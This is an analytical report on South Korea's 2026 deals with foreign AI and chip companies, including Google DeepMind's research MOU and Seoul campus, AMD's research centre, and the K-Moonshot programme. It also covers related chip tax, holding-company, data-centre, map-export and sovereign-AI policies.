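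A modest discount on electricity would matter less to investors than Cho suggests, though he is right that they want to know the price. Taking 10 won off each kilowatt-hour would save a 1 GW site 88 billion won a year. GS's figures put the GPUs and other equipment for a site of that size at about 37.5 trillion won. If they last five years, the owner loses about 625 billion won of their value every month, whether or not they are running. Leaving the processors idle for one month because a power line wasn't ready would therefore cost about seven times what the discount saves in a year. A delay of just over two months would cost as much as the first stage of lines for the Honam chip cluster. Operators this large can afford to pay for their own connections, and would probably do so gladly if the line came on time.

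## Google DeepMind's research partnership and Seoul campus

Under its agreement with the science ministry, Google DeepMind offers Korean scientists its AI research tools and some contact with its staff. In return, Korea offers scientific data, capable researchers and a national programme in which to try the tools. The agreement involves no memory chips, GPUs or data centres, and neither side has announced a payment. This makes it cheap, but harder to check than the promise of processors, because there are no hardware deliveries to count.

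### Three days in Seoul

Hassabis's visit from 27 to 29 April 2026 was his first to Korea since 2016, when his only public engagement was the AlphaGo match. On the first day he met President Lee and signed the MOU, and on the second he met the heads of Samsung, SK, Hyundai and LG. On the third he held a closed meeting with 17 companies and played a commemorative game of Go with the Korean champion Shin Jin-seo, according to Financial News' *Korea Has the Potential to Become a Global Hub for Manufacturing* (2026).

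Much of Hassabis's trip was ordinary business development. *Google to build AI campus in South Korea, presidential office says* (Kim and Jin, 2026) quotes him as wanting to "instigate new joint projects" with Samsung, SK hynix, LG and Boston Dynamics, Hyundai's robot company, but he didn't name a specific project. Google also needs a lot of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for its own AI processors, so memory may well have come up, but nobody announced a memory deal.

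### What the memorandum covers

The MOU covers joint scientific research, training for AI talent, and the responsible use of AI, which includes work with Korea's AI safety institute. Google DeepMind's *Announcing our partnership with the Republic of Korea* (2026) lists five tools for the joint research.

| Tool | What it does | DeepMind's wording on its use in Korea |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Designs and improves algorithms | An example of a model for the first collaborations |
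| AlphaGenome | Predicts how mutations in DNA affect genes | An example of a model for the first collaborations |
| AlphaFold | Predicts the structure of proteins, DNA and RNA | "will explore" faster predictions |
| AI co-scientist | Uses several AI agents to propose and check hypotheses | "look forward to" joint exploration and technical advice |
| WeatherNext | Forecasts the weather | "will explore" work on extreme weather and renewable power |

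AlphaFold is the most famous of these. Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take years, but AlphaFold predicts it from the order of the molecules in the chain. AlphaEvolve writes many versions of a program, scores them automatically and builds on the best. It suits problems where a computer can measure success, such as running a power grid at the lowest cost.

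DeepMind names Seoul National University, the science university KAIST and the ministry's three AI Bio Innovation Hubs as its first possible partners. The ministry wants joint research and staff exchanges to centre on a new National Science AI Research Center, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT and Google DeepMind Partner on 'K-Moonshot'* (2026). The center was due to start work in May 2026.

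DeepMind uses firm wording for only two main plans, saying that Google "will establish" a campus and that DeepMind "will collaborate" with the safety institute. It says it "will begin by exploring collaborations" with the universities and the bio hubs, and that it is also "exploring" internships for Korean students.

DeepMind didn't promise a specific number of internships, funded posts or user accounts, though it could have done so without knowing how the research would turn out. Some of its caution is reasonable, because nobody can promise a discovery and a laboratory may find after a month that a tool doesn't suit its problem.

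It is also unclear how much of the access is new. DeepMind says more than 85,000 researchers in Korea already use AlphaFold, and anyone can look up its published predictions for free, so an agreement that only lets Korean scientists use it would add little. They would gain more from working with the people who build such models, or from newer tools that Google has shared less widely. AI co-scientist and AlphaEvolve seem the most likely candidates.

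### Differing accounts of the campus

The presidential office and the ministry described a larger and more definite agreement than DeepMind did.

| Subject | Presidential office or science ministry | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Campus | A new AI campus in Seoul, to open in 2026 | "an AI-focused facility within its Seoul offices", with no date |
| Its rank | First of its kind in the world | No claim |
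| Visiting engineers | At least ten requested from Google's US headquarters | Not mentioned |
| Research | Joint research and exchanges of researchers | Collaborations to explore |
| Internships | The two sides will develop opportunities | Under exploration |
| Follow-up | Joint working group, online meetings every quarter, one meeting in person each year | Not mentioned |

Google was setting aside space for the Seoul campus in offices it already had. The investment is therefore much smaller than the word "campus" implies, and Google could easily reverse it. The campus may be no less useful for this, since scientists mostly need colleagues, computers and a meeting room.

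Google for Startups, Google's programme for young companies, paused operations at its Campus Seoul on 13 March 2026, six weeks before Hassabis arrived, and promised news of a "next chapter". Kim expected the AI campus to help Google work with start-ups as well as researchers, so it may partly replace the earlier campus rather than give Korea a wholly new institution.

Kim described the Seoul campus as the first in the world. Quartz (2026) and The Next Web's *Google DeepMind to open its first AI campus in the world* (2026) repeated the claim, but Financial News called it the first outside Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters. The two descriptions conflict if Britain already has a campus.

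Neither version of the claim to be first means much, because Google had opened a similar hub in Germany seven weeks earlier, even though Germany has no large maker of HBM. *We’re opening the Google AI Center Berlin* (Matias, 2026) describes a place where staff from DeepMind, Google Research and Google Cloud meet people from science, business and politics. It opened alongside a long-term research partnership with the Technical University of Munich. Seoul can be first only if a "campus" differs in some important way from a "center", and Google hasn't explained how.

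Accounts also differ on how Hassabis answered the request for ten engineers. Yi quotes Kim Yong-beom as saying that Hassabis "instantly accepted" it, whereas Kim and Jin report that he would consider it. Both articles rely on Kim Yong-beom's account of a private conversation, so they differ over what he said or meant. Hassabis may have agreed at once to look into the request. The safer reading is that he agreed to consider it, particularly since DeepMind's announcement doesn't mention any engineers.

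### K-Moonshot

Both sides tie the partnership to K-Moonshot, so its value to Korea depends a good deal on that programme. The science ministry's (과학기술정보통신부) February strategy, *AI시대 과학기술 경쟁력 대도약을 위한 K-문샷 추진전략(안)* (2026), has two main goals. The first is to double Korea's research productivity by 2030. The ministry measures this by Korea's share of the world's most-cited 1% of papers, which would rise from 4.1% in 2023 to 8.2%, putting Korea about fifth. The second is to complete 12 missions by 2035. The candidates in February included ten blockbuster drugs developed with AI, a small fusion reactor that generates electricity and an error-corrected quantum computer.

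Tools that every country has won't do much to raise Korea's share of the top papers. If AlphaFold helps a biologist in Boston as much as one in Seoul, both may do better work without changing that share. To raise it, Korean researchers would have to get new tools sooner than others or use them better.

DeepMind could in principle give Korean researchers earlier access, but it has similar relationships elsewhere and describes the Korean agreement as part of a wider initiative of national partnerships. It is also helping with the American Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity of American research within ten years and which the ministry's strategy presents as a foreign example. At least one of Korea's rivals for citations therefore has the same supplier. Kohli and Lue's *Google DeepMind Supports U.S. Department of Energy on Genesis* describes DeepMind's agreement with the department,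 one of 24 that the department made with companies and other organisations in December 2025.

The ministry supports its case for AI with a finding that researchers who use it publish three times as many papers as those who don't and receive almost five times as many citations. AI's effect is probably much smaller than this, because ambitious researchers with large teams are more likely to take up a new tool and would publish more than others even without it.

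Using the tools better is the more promising route, and most of what that requires has to come from Korea. The strategy describes research data as scattered and incomplete, and proposes combining the data of 23 public research institutes and science universities. It also sets aside more than 8,000 GPUs for science, including at least 3,000 from the state's own purchases. The strategy also includes laboratories where robots run experiments day and night. These matter because an AI model that suggests a hundred new materials is of little use if a laboratory can test only two a month.

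One K-Moonshot mission overlaps with DeepMind's AI co-scientist. The ministry wants the world's best "AI scientist", a system that would form hypotheses with researchers and carry out experiments by 2030, and make discoveries entirely by itself by 2035. AI co-scientist already does some of the first stage by proposing hypotheses and helping to check them. DeepMind has offered to advise the ministry on how to build AI co-scientist into the Korean project.

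The strategy allows for this, since it combines buying private technology with developing Korea's own over the longer term. This seems sensible because Korean researchers can use a good tool now, while the public institutes concentrate on connecting it to Korean data and laboratories. The danger is that DeepMind advises on a project that might otherwise compete with its product, and the ministry could end up with a national AI scientist whose most important part belongs to Google.

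Korea's most valuable contribution is probably its data. The strategy offers companies that join K-Moonshot priority use of national research data, large experimental facilities and state GPUs, a share of the intellectual property, and help with subscriptions to their services. The ministry designed these incentives mainly for Korean companies. Public descriptions of the MOU mention "utilization of scientific data" but do not specify whose data or on what terms. Korea could reasonably ask for more than exploration in return if Google is to receive records that public institutes spent decades collecting.

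### Hassabis's new job

Hassabis stopped running DeepMind just over three months after he signed the MOU. On 5 August 2026 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced that Hassabis would succeed Jeff Dean as chief scientist and also become DeepMind's chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over as its head. Hassabis still leads Isomorphic Labs, Google's sister company for drug discovery. *구글 '전설' 수석과학자 제프 딘 퇴사…'노벨상' 하사비스가 승계* (현대인, 2026) quotes Hassabis as saying that he wanted time and room to concentrate on the big picture.

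According to 김 (2026), in *[SW키트] 구글딥마인드, AI 사업 중심 조직 개편…연구소 색채 줄여*, the change was smaller than it looked because Kavukcuoglu had already been running the research organisation while Hassabis spent more of his time on the effects of advanced AI on society. If so, Hassabis was not managing most of the engineers when President Lee asked him for ten of them in April.

Other changes at DeepMind probably matter more to Korean scientists. 김 also reports that Google broke up the team whose work won the Nobel Prize in chemistry and moved its members to Gemini, Google's general AI model. John Jumper, who shared that prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, had left by then. 서울신문's *노벨상 수상자도 구글 떠났다…AI 인재 쟁탈전 본격화* (2026) cites him as a leading example of DeepMind researchers moving to OpenAI and Anthropic. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, has also left.

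Google is trying to turn research into products faster, and in August it decided to merge DeepMind's non-technical support teams into its own, according to 박진형 (2026), in *구글, 딥마인드 일부 조직 본사 흡수…AI 개발·수익화 속도*. A partnership with a foreign government ministry probably needs such staff as much as scientists. Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's new head, told the Financial Times in late November that Google was back among the leaders in frontier AI, according to 이 (2026), in *구글 딥마인드 수장 “AI 선두권 복귀”…AGI 개발 속도*. His attention seems to be on the race with OpenAI and Anthropic, and sending ten engineers to Seoul to help biologists would leave fewer for that race.

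AlphaFold and the other tools will still work, and Google may well keep improving them. Hassabis remains in a senior post. Pichai said the purpose of the change was to plan the future of science as well as of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. As chief scientist, Hassabis could be a good advocate for Korea inside Google, with more time for it than before.

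Google's Korean partnership needs an advocate more than Nvidia's sales do, because Google earns nothing immediately from advising a Korean laboratory. It could eventually gain customers, scientific data and goodwill in a country where it also wants permission to export map data, but a manager under pressure to ship the next model can easily put that work off.

### What existed by December 2026

Google doesn't appear to have announced the opening of the campus by early December 2026, but Kim's deadline was the end of the year. Because the campus will be inside existing offices, Google could meet the deadline by doing little more than refitting a floor and holding a ceremony. The number of scientists who work there will therefore be a better measure of progress than whether it opens on time.

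There is also no clear public sign of the ten engineers, an internship scheme or a named joint research project. The working group should have held at least two of its quarterly meetings by then. It may have made progress in private, and projects between universities and companies often take more than seven months to arrange. The most concrete sign is a 20 May headline, which 김 links to, about government discussions on adopting AI co-scientist and AlphaEvolve. Adoption could mean free trials for a few laboratories or a paid service for many.

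Korea has moved faster on its own part of the work. In August the science ministry started four teams to develop AI for difficult scientific problems, two at KAIST and one each at Seoul National University and the science university DGIST. The ministry will fund them for five years, 박 (2026) reports in *KAIST·DGIST·서울대, AI로 과학 난제 해결 나선다*. Ministers approved a detailed K-Moonshot roadmap in September, and the ministry held a seminar on data standards and computing in November, according to 송 (2026) in *과기정통부, 'K문샷 정책 세미나' 개최…“AI 활용 제도·인프라 전폭 지원*.

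The ministry also plans to spend about 250 billion won (roughly $190 million) in 2027 on AI for drug development. 송 (2026) reports in *과기정통부, 내년 AI 신약 개발에 2500억 투입…개발기간 90% 단축* that the money will go to areas where Korea is relatively weak, including biological data, late clinical trials and the prediction of toxic effects. The ministry aims to develop drugs ten times as fast by 2035. That target looks extremely ambitious, because much of a drug's development time is spent in trials on patients, which a better model of proteins can't shorten by much.

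The DeepMind agreement is small next to these sums. If Google did send ten engineers and each cost it $1 million a year, a year of their time would cost $10 million, around a twentieth of what Korea plans to spend on AI for drugs alone. They could still be worth more than that if they taught Korean teams methods that nobody outside DeepMind knows well. But K-Moonshot's success will depend mainly on Korean money, data and laboratories.

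### AMD's research centre

AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in GPUs, has made a more definite offer. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, signed an MOU with Bae in San Francisco on 23 July 2026, the day before President Lee's summit there. AMD was to "begin preparations" for an AI Center of Excellence in Korea. *AMD, science ministry team up to set up AI R&D center* (Nam, 2026) describes a centre for joint research, software development and the testing of computing technology.

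By October the plan was firmer. Su met Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister of science, in Seoul on the 7th to review progress, and AMD announced that it would set up the centre by the end of the year and hire hundreds of researchers. *AMD to establish AI research center in Korea this year, hire hundreds* (Hyun, 2026) reports that the company also plans to help train people at graduate level. The centre had not yet opened, and AMD gave no exact number or date for the hiring, but hundreds of researchers are a far larger commitment than the ten engineers Hassabis may only have agreed to consider.

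AMD has an obvious commercial reason to go further, because every Korean chip that works well with its own gives customers another alternative to buying everything from Nvidia. It wants to combine its processors with Korean neural processing units (NPUs), chips built for AI calculations, in systems that send each task to the chip that handles it most cheaply. Su discussed this with 13 Korean companies on the same visit, including the NPU makers FuriosaAI and DEEPX, which want AMD's help in selling abroad.

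The ministry still has to turn the companies' proposals into joint projects, but both sides can see what they would gain, and those gains don't depend on Su's affection for Korea. Google's benefit from the DeepMind agreement is less immediate.

DeepMind's plan would bring experienced engineers into Korea, whereas AMD would mostly hire researchers there, presumably including many Koreans. Filling even 500 new posts would take fewer than 1% of Korea's AI specialists. Well-paid jobs in Seoul might also persuade some specialists to stay instead of moving to California. But AMD will be competing for staff with the start-ups it has promised to help, which can seldom match the pay of a large American company.

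Internships at DeepMind carry a similar risk, depending on where they are. The ministry wants students to experience the company's research environment, which could mean going to London, and a student who does well there may never come back. Hassabis, however, spoke of internships "at our AI hub", apparently in Seoul. Those would be better for Korea even if the research were less exciting.

### SoftBank and chip designers

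SoftBank's contribution is training through Arm, which sells designs that other companies build into their own processors. Kim said Arm's December 2025 MOU with the industry ministry would train about 1,400 chip designers. The training addresses a real gap, because Korea leads the world in memory chips but is much weaker at designing other kinds.

It would also benefit Arm, because engineers who learn with its designs will probably keep using them, and their employers will pay for licences. There is nothing wrong with that, but a course that taught only Arm's technology would be less useful to Korea than one that also covered RISC-V, the free alternative. The industry ministry can influence what is taught until the curriculum is settled.

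Anyone can compare Arm's target with the number of graduates. DeepMind's agreement has no such figure, although its working group could easily add some: how many engineers will come to Seoul and for how long, how many students will get internships, and which laboratories will be able to use AI co-scientist. Google could meet quite generous targets at little cost. If it declined to set any, Korea would at least know how far to rely on the partnership before sharing its research data.

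## Public money, rule changes and market access

In these deals, Korea offers public money, changes in the law and easier access to its market. AI companies have received less of this than one might expect from the publicity around the meetings. Most of the money and legal help goes to Samsung and SK hynix, which wanted it anyway. Korea made its clearest concession to a foreign company, on map data, while the US was threatening higher tariffs.

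| Measure | Who wanted it | Position in early December 2026 | Public link to a company meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| State purchase of GPUs | Korean government | About 21,000 secured | Huang's promise to Lee, October 2025 |
| Higher tax credit for chip investment | Korean chipmakers | Law since February 2025 | None; older than Lee's presidency |
| State aid for chip-cluster infrastructure | Korean chipmakers | In force since August 2026 | None known |
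| Pension fund agreements with US venture firms | Korean government | MOUs without announced amounts | Same day as Lee's meeting with the firms |
| Looser holding-company rule | SK | Apparently still a bill | Lee raised the wider issue when Altman visited |
| AI data centre act | Data-centre industry, both main parties | Passed; takes effect in early 2027 | None known |
| Export of map data | Google, US government | Approved with conditions | Kim denies any |
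| Easier cloud certification | US cloud companies and government | Lowest level open to them | None known |
| Limits on platform rules | US government | Promise not to discriminate | None known |

### Where the money goes

The GPU purchase is the only large spending item that goes fairly directly to a company Lee has courted. At the average price implied by Yonhap's estimate for the whole Korean order, the government's 50,000 GPUs would cost about 2.7 trillion won ($2 billion), spread over several years. That is a third of one percent of planned public spending for 2027 alone. Because Korea gets the GPUs in return, the spending is more a purchase than a concession.

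Tax relief for chipmakers costs far more. On 27 February 2025, parliament raised the tax credit for semiconductor investment from 15% to 20% for large and medium-sized companies, and from 25% to 30% for small ones, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'5%p Increase in Tax Credit for Semiconductor Companies' K-Chips Act Passed*. The credit is deducted directly from a company's tax bill, so SK hynix, which planned to invest in the high 40 trillions of won in 2026, could save more than 9 trillion won if all of that spending qualified. The same round of tax bills added AI to the technologies that earn higher credits, according to the newspaper's *Tax Law Amendment Including Increased Semiconductor Tax Credit Rate Passes Finance Committee*.

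Altman had visited Samsung about three weeks before the vote, but there is little reason to link the two events. Lee was not yet president, and the credit applies to any chip investment, regardless of who buys the chips.

Chipmakers may soon also get a tax credit for domestic production, which the finance ministry proposed in August 2026, according to Samil PwC's *MOFE Announces Korea’s 2026 tax reform proposals* (2026). The Korea Herald's *Tax credits for strategic product manufacturers, legal framework for mega-regional industrial zones* (2026) still listed such a credit as a proposed bill on 9 November. Because a production credit is based on output, a company could keep receiving it long after finishing its factory.

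The state can also pay for the infrastructure around a factory. Parliament passed the Semiconductor Special Act on 29 January 2026, which provides a legal basis for state support of power, water and roads at chip clusters (The Asia Business Daily, *Semiconductor Special Act Passes National Assembly*, 2026). Since 11 August, national and local governments have been able to cover up to 100% of these costs (Song, *The Special Act on Semiconductors Took Effect Today*, 2026). But two months later, KEPCO still expected Samsung and SK hynix to pay over 80% of the cost of the first power lines to the Honam cluster.

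On 25 July 2026, in *Opening Remarks by President Lee Jae Myung*, President Lee (2026) promised investors in San Francisco that he would combine the Korea Fund of Funds, which invests in venture funds, with the state-backed National Growth Fund, pension funds and private capital to help promising start-ups grow into global companies. Nguyen reports that the National Pension Service signed its MOUs with the six American venture firms that day. Neither side announced an amount.

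A big pension fund can have good reasons to invest in American venture capital, and an MOU doesn't oblige it to. The problem is treating pension money like growth-fund money. A growth fund exists to support industry and may reasonably accept a lower return, whereas the pension service invests workers' contributions and has to pay their pensions. The agreements cost Korea nothing if the pension service chooses American funds for their returns, but future pensioners bear the loss if it chooses them as a diplomatic favour or because they promise to back Korean start-ups. Without amounts or investment criteria, outsiders can't tell which reason will guide its choices.

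### The rule Lee raised with Altman

Since 1982, Korean law has generally stopped industrial companies from owning or controlling financial ones, to keep conglomerates from using financial firms' money for themselves and passing their own risks on to savers. On 1 October 2025, after Altman had signed his agreements with Samsung and SK, Lee told officials in a closed meeting that they could consider easing this rule to help companies raise investment funds, provided there were safeguards against monopoly. Asia Business Daily quotes Kim as saying that OpenAI's request would theoretically require about two new factories.

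This is the best-supported link between a meeting and a rule in the series, because it comes from Kim's own briefing. MLex's Wooyoung Lee (2025), in *South Korea antitrust chief urges caution on easing of financial-industrial separation rule*, also reports that ministries began their review on the president's instruction. By Kim's account, though, the idea was President Lee's and OpenAI supplied the reason for it.

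*The Out-of-Place Debate Over Easing the Separation Between Finance and Industry*, a column in The Asia Business Daily, said the need for the change was "not immediately clear". That is a fair reaction, since making memory chips is not a financial business. A different rule, on holding companies, connects memory factories to the separation of finance and industry.

SK Inc. is a holding company, meaning it exists mainly to own other companies. In late 2025 it owned 31.5% of SK Square, which owned 20.07% of SK hynix, making SK hynix a "grandchild" of SK Inc. The law lets a grandchild have a subsidiary only if it owns 100% of the subsidiary's shares. According to The Korea Times' *Will new shareholding rule encourage conglomerates' investments?* (2025), the rule is meant to keep conglomerates to three tiers, so that a family can't control a long chain of companies with a little money at the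 top.

SK hynix therefore can't set up a company to build a factory and sell outside investors a stake in that company. Issuing new SK hynix shares is also difficult, because SK Square must keep at least 20% of SK hynix. Given SK Square's 2025 stake, issuing new shares equal to just 0.35% of the existing ones would have reduced its holding to that minimum unless it bought some of them.

The government wants to lower the required ownership stake from 100% to 50% for advanced industries. Suppose SK hynix sets up a company to build a factory costing 100 trillion won, and lenders provide 60 trillion. Under the current rule, SK hynix must provide the other 40 trillion itself. Under a 50% rule, it could provide 20 trillion and get the other 20 trillion from investors. The new company would own the factory and lease it to SK hynix, whose payments would cover the loans and the investors' return.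 This counts as financial leasing, so the plan also needs an exception to the rules separating industry and finance.

SK would gain the most, because Samsung isn't organised under a holding company. Chey asked for looser rules in November 2025 as head of the Korean chamber of commerce, according to Financial News (2025). Kwak Noh-jung, SK hynix's chief executive, asked again at a meeting with Lee on 10 December (The Asia Business Daily's *Kwak Nojung*). Two weeks later, SK hynix publicly backed the 50% threshold, saying the projected cost of its Yongin cluster had risen from 120 trillion won in 2019 to 600 trillion, according to Dataconomy. In 2021, long before Altman's visit, the rule meant that SK hynix had to buy all of the chipmaker Key Foundry to take it over.

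Joo Byung-ki, who chairs the Fair Trade Commission, the competition regulator, refused to change decades-old rules "just because of complaints from a few companies", according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Investment Spurs Separation Rule Relaxation Debate*. He wanted companies to use their profits, bonds and the ordinary financial markets first. The civic group Solidarity for Economic Reform made a similar objection and also warned that a state investment fund joining SK's plan might receive only lease payments, while SK hynix and Chey kept most of the profit from the chips.

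Lee, by contrast, told leaders of Samsung and SK hynix that concerns about monopoly were "already a thing of the past" in advanced industries needing huge investment, according to Financial News. Yet the two companies take five-sixths of the world's HBM revenue.

Parliament doesn't appear to have passed the change by early December 2026, a year after the government announced the 50% plan. Wang (2026), in *South Korean bill could let SK Hynix bring in outside investors*, reported a bill in July for jointly funded semiconductor ventures. The government hoped to ease the rule in the second half of the year, according to 김 (2026), in *반도체 투자 위해 지주사 규제 완화…증손회사 50% 특례 '쟁점'*. The law to be amended was on the ruling party's list of nine bills to pass by the end of 2026 (Kong and Hwang, 2026, *Race to Develop Semiconductor and Military Airfield Projects*).

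In October, meanwhile, Joo backed raising the minimum stake that holding companies must keep in listed subsidiaries from 30% to 50%, even if this made it harder to raise money, as Edaily's *주병기 “상장 자·손자회사 의무지분율 50%로…중복상장 유인 줄어들 것* (2026) reports. SK Square is subject to an older minimum of 20%. Without an exception for such cases, it would have to more than double its stake in SK hynix.

SK's case for the change has also weakened. SK hynix now plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, so it could pay for many clean rooms out of profits, as Joo advised. In a slump it could not do this, but few investors would be willing to share the cost of a memory factory then either.

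### Permits, labour and data

The meetings had little influence on the AI data centre act. Its first version reached parliament in May 2025, before Lee took office, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AIDC Special Act Passes National Assembly*. Parliament later merged six bills from both sides and passed the combined bill on 7 May 2026. One of the opposition sponsors, Lee Hae-min, has since become the president's senior secretary for AI.

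Under the permit process described by the law firm Shin & Kim, an operator will file one application with the science minister, covering the building, its energy use and its effect on the grid. Each agency will then have a fixed period to refuse, such as 150 days for the grid assessment and 90 for the energy plan. If an agency doesn't refuse in time, the approval will take effect automatically the next day.

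The act also exempts data centres outside the capital region from the grid assessment, though the science ministry's draft would limit this to 50 MW. Operators may buy renewable power directly from generators and no longer have to follow lift and parking rules suited to offices. Digital Today reports that a committee removed a similar right to buy power directly from gas plants because of concern about the burden on the national grid. That right would probably have helped large sites that run all night more than the parking exemption does.

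Shin & Kim say the AI data centre act takes effect in February 2027, while Digital Today's *AI strategy committee begins preparations to implement AIDC special act* gives March. Parliament had already voted for quick approvals when Amodei asked Lee for them in July 2026, but no operator could use the new procedure yet. His request may still affect how generously officials write the detailed rules. Tax relief is less certain. Digital Policy Alert's *Special Act on Promotion of Artificial Intelligence Data Centres* (2026) describes a January bill that proposed tax cuts for building data centres, but Shin & Kim list none among the final act's main provisions.

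The most disputed proposals are for the Honam chip factories. On 20 October 2026 the ruling party introduced a bill for special economic zones with faster permits and financial and tax incentives (Jung, 2026, *Ruling party introduces chip cluster bill as union opposes labor exemptions*). One provision would let research staff with incomes in the top 3% agree to work beyond the legal limit of 52 hours a week. Others would allow more agency workers in manufacturing and double the limit on fixed-term contracts to four years.

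The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, one of the country's big union federations, condemned the bill. The ruling party's floor leader, Han Byung-do, promised a second version without the labour exemptions but set no deadline, and The Korea Herald still listed the zone law as a proposal in November. The bill's terms are for Samsung and SK hynix, so if workers end up with weaker protection, it will be misleading to attribute that to the effort to attract OpenAI or Nvidia.

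Parliament also amended the privacy law on 20 August 2026, adding special provisions for AI development. Until then, according to the privacy regulator (PIPC, 2026), a company needed separate consent or another legal basis to train a model on personal data it had collected for a different purpose. The regulator says the demand for better training data came from practitioners in general. Naver and foreign companies with many Korean users could all benefit, but the regulator doesn't link the change to any of the visits.

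### Google's map

Google had wanted to export Korea's 1:5,000 map since 2007. One centimetre on such a map stands for 50 metres, so it shows individual roads and buildings. Google already had data at this scale from SK's T Map but couldn't move it to its servers abroad, and foreign visitors found that Google Maps worked badly in Korea. The government refused Google's requests in 2007 and 2016 because the maps might expose military bases. Google applied again in February 2025, and an interagency body approved the export on 27 February 2026 (Moon, 2026, *Korea clears exporting map data for Google, ends 19-year dispute*).

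Under the approval, Google's Korean partners must process the raw data on servers in Korea, and the government must approve the edited map before it leaves the country, according to The Korea Times (2026). Google may use the map only for navigation and directions, and must station a responsible officer in Korea. It must also leave out contour lines (AP, 2026) and blur military sites (Shim, 2026, *South Korea approves Google bid to export high precision map data*). The government can suspend or revoke the permission if Google breaks the conditions.

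Kim called the Hassabis meeting and the map question "completely unrelated", and the dates largely support him. The government had approved the export exactly two months before Hassabis met Lee, so Lee couldn't have offered approval at the meeting in exchange for a campus in Seoul. Hassabis also ran an AI laboratory and had no obvious role in the map question.

No public document links the map to the DeepMind agreement, but two facts mean a connection can't be entirely ruled out. Google still needed the government's approval for the edited map, so it had a reason to stay on good terms. Asia Business Daily also lists Wilson White, Google's global head of public policy, among those at the meeting, though someone in his position might attend any meeting between his company and a president.

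The evidence of a link to Washington is much stronger. In the joint fact sheet on its trade deal with the United States in November 2025, South Korea promised to make it easier to transfer data across borders, specifically including location data. JURIST's *South Korea conditionally approves Google’s high-precision map data export* reports that South Korea weighed trade as well as security when it reviewed Google's request. The Asia Business Daily linked the approval to trade more directly in its headline, *High-Precision Map Export Approved Under US Trade Pressure*.

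The map was a small part of what Washington wanted. In March 2026, parliament voted 226 to 8 for a law on investing $350 billion in American strategic industries, after President Trump threatened to raise tariffs on Korean goods from 15% to 25% (JURIST's *South Korea commits $350 billion to US strategic industries* (2026)). The planned investment is about 175 times the likely cost of the government's GPUs. Google gained from the map decision, but neither that decision nor the investment law should be seen mainly as a concession in return for AI partnerships.

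Much of the harm falls on Naver and Kakao, because their maps bring customers to their search, shopping and transport services. The Korea Times' *Google wins Korea map access after 20-year freeze* cites experts who estimate possible damage of up to 197 trillion won over ten years. That would be about 0.75% of the economy each year, which seems far too much for a better navigation app. Others expect competition from Google to make Korean companies innovate faster, and tourists will benefit. Financial News (2026) reports that the industry worries most about the shift in policy. Korea had never before let a foreign company have such data, so the next applicant will have a precedent to cite.

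### Cloud services and platforms

American companies also want easier access to Korea's public-sector cloud market. A cloud service needs a certificate from the Cloud Security Assurance Program before most Korean public agencies can use it. Since 2023 the programme has had three levels, and the lowest lets providers separate public data from other customers' data with software instead of separate machines. Microsoft, Google and AWS obtained this level between December 2024 and April 2025, before Lee became president. The higher levels cover more sensitive government work, and their requirements are much harder for global cloud providers to meet. American trade officials have long called these requirements a barrier.

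A separate dispute concerns Korean legislators' proposals to limit dominant online platforms, for instance by stopping them from favouring their own services over competitors'. The rules could bind Naver and Kakao as well as Google and Apple, but the US government fears that they would single out US companies. In the November 2025 fact sheet, Korea promised that its platform rules and network fees wouldn't discriminate against American companies. Korea could still pass a law that treats Naver and Google alike, but even that could now start a dispute over tariffs.

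None of the published agreements with AI companies appears to cover either subject. AWS would benefit from easier certification, and during the APEC meetings it announced an investment of about $5 billion, but there is no public evidence that one was a condition of the other.

### Permanent laws for provisional promises

Governments commonly offer incentives to attract large investments. The United States awarded Samsung more than $4.7 billion for its factories in Texas. Much of what Korea offers also requires little public money, and is useful even if the visiting AI leaders never build anything there. A 150-day deadline does little harm if officials do the assessment properly, and it helps a Korean data-centre company as much as AWS. Laws that apply to everyone are better in this respect than private favours, which are available only to companies that get to meet the president.

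A law usually lasts longer than a letter of intent. OpenAI can abandon its plan for 900,000 wafers a month without owing anyone damages. If parliament had changed the holding-company rule in October 2025 to help meet that demand, the new rule would remain in force even if OpenAI did so. It would also be hard to reverse, because by then investors might own nearly half of a factory company and would object to selling their shares. Naver has a similar problem with the map. The government can withdraw Google's permission, but it can't give Naver back the customers it has lost in the meantime.

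Parliament's slowness has so far protected Korea from the worst of this. More than a year after Altman's visit, legislators can see that the letters haven't led to an announced supply contract and that SK hynix has become rich enough to pay for much of its own expansion. They can also ask for something definite in return. According to Edaily (이데일리), the version of the holding-company change that the government and ruling party discussed in July was for chip factories outside the capital region. Under that version, SK would have to build somewhere like Honam before it could bring in outside investors, so Korea would get a factory for granting the exception.

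## Foreign AI models and Korea's own

While President Lee invites foreign AI companies to Korea, his science ministry is paying Korean companies to build competing models. The ministry wants sovereign AI, meaning models, data and computing that a country can run and control without a foreign company's consent. Partnerships with foreign companies help this effort because Korean developers need more of the Nvidia GPUs they use to train their models. But they also hinder it, since a conglomerate that chooses Claude or ChatGPT has less reason to buy a Korean model.

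### The national model competition

The ministry launched its project for national foundation models in June 2025. A foundation model is a large model, trained on huge amounts of text and other data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The leading models are those released in the previous six months, so the target rises as those models improve.

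The ministry lent the teams GPUs and planned to eliminate some after each round. It began with five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI. It then changed its rules to admit one more team, and another start-up, Motif Technologies, won the place. On 18 August it cut Motif, as Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*.

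Naver lost its place because its model used a foreign component, an image encoder from Alibaba's Qwen models, which turns pictures into numbers the model can process. The ministry wanted teams to train their models from scratch and decided that Naver's wasn't independent enough. Naver replied that the encoder was a standard part and that it had built the core of the model itself. Critics made similar accusations against Upstage and SK Telecom, but both companies denied the accusations and kept their places.

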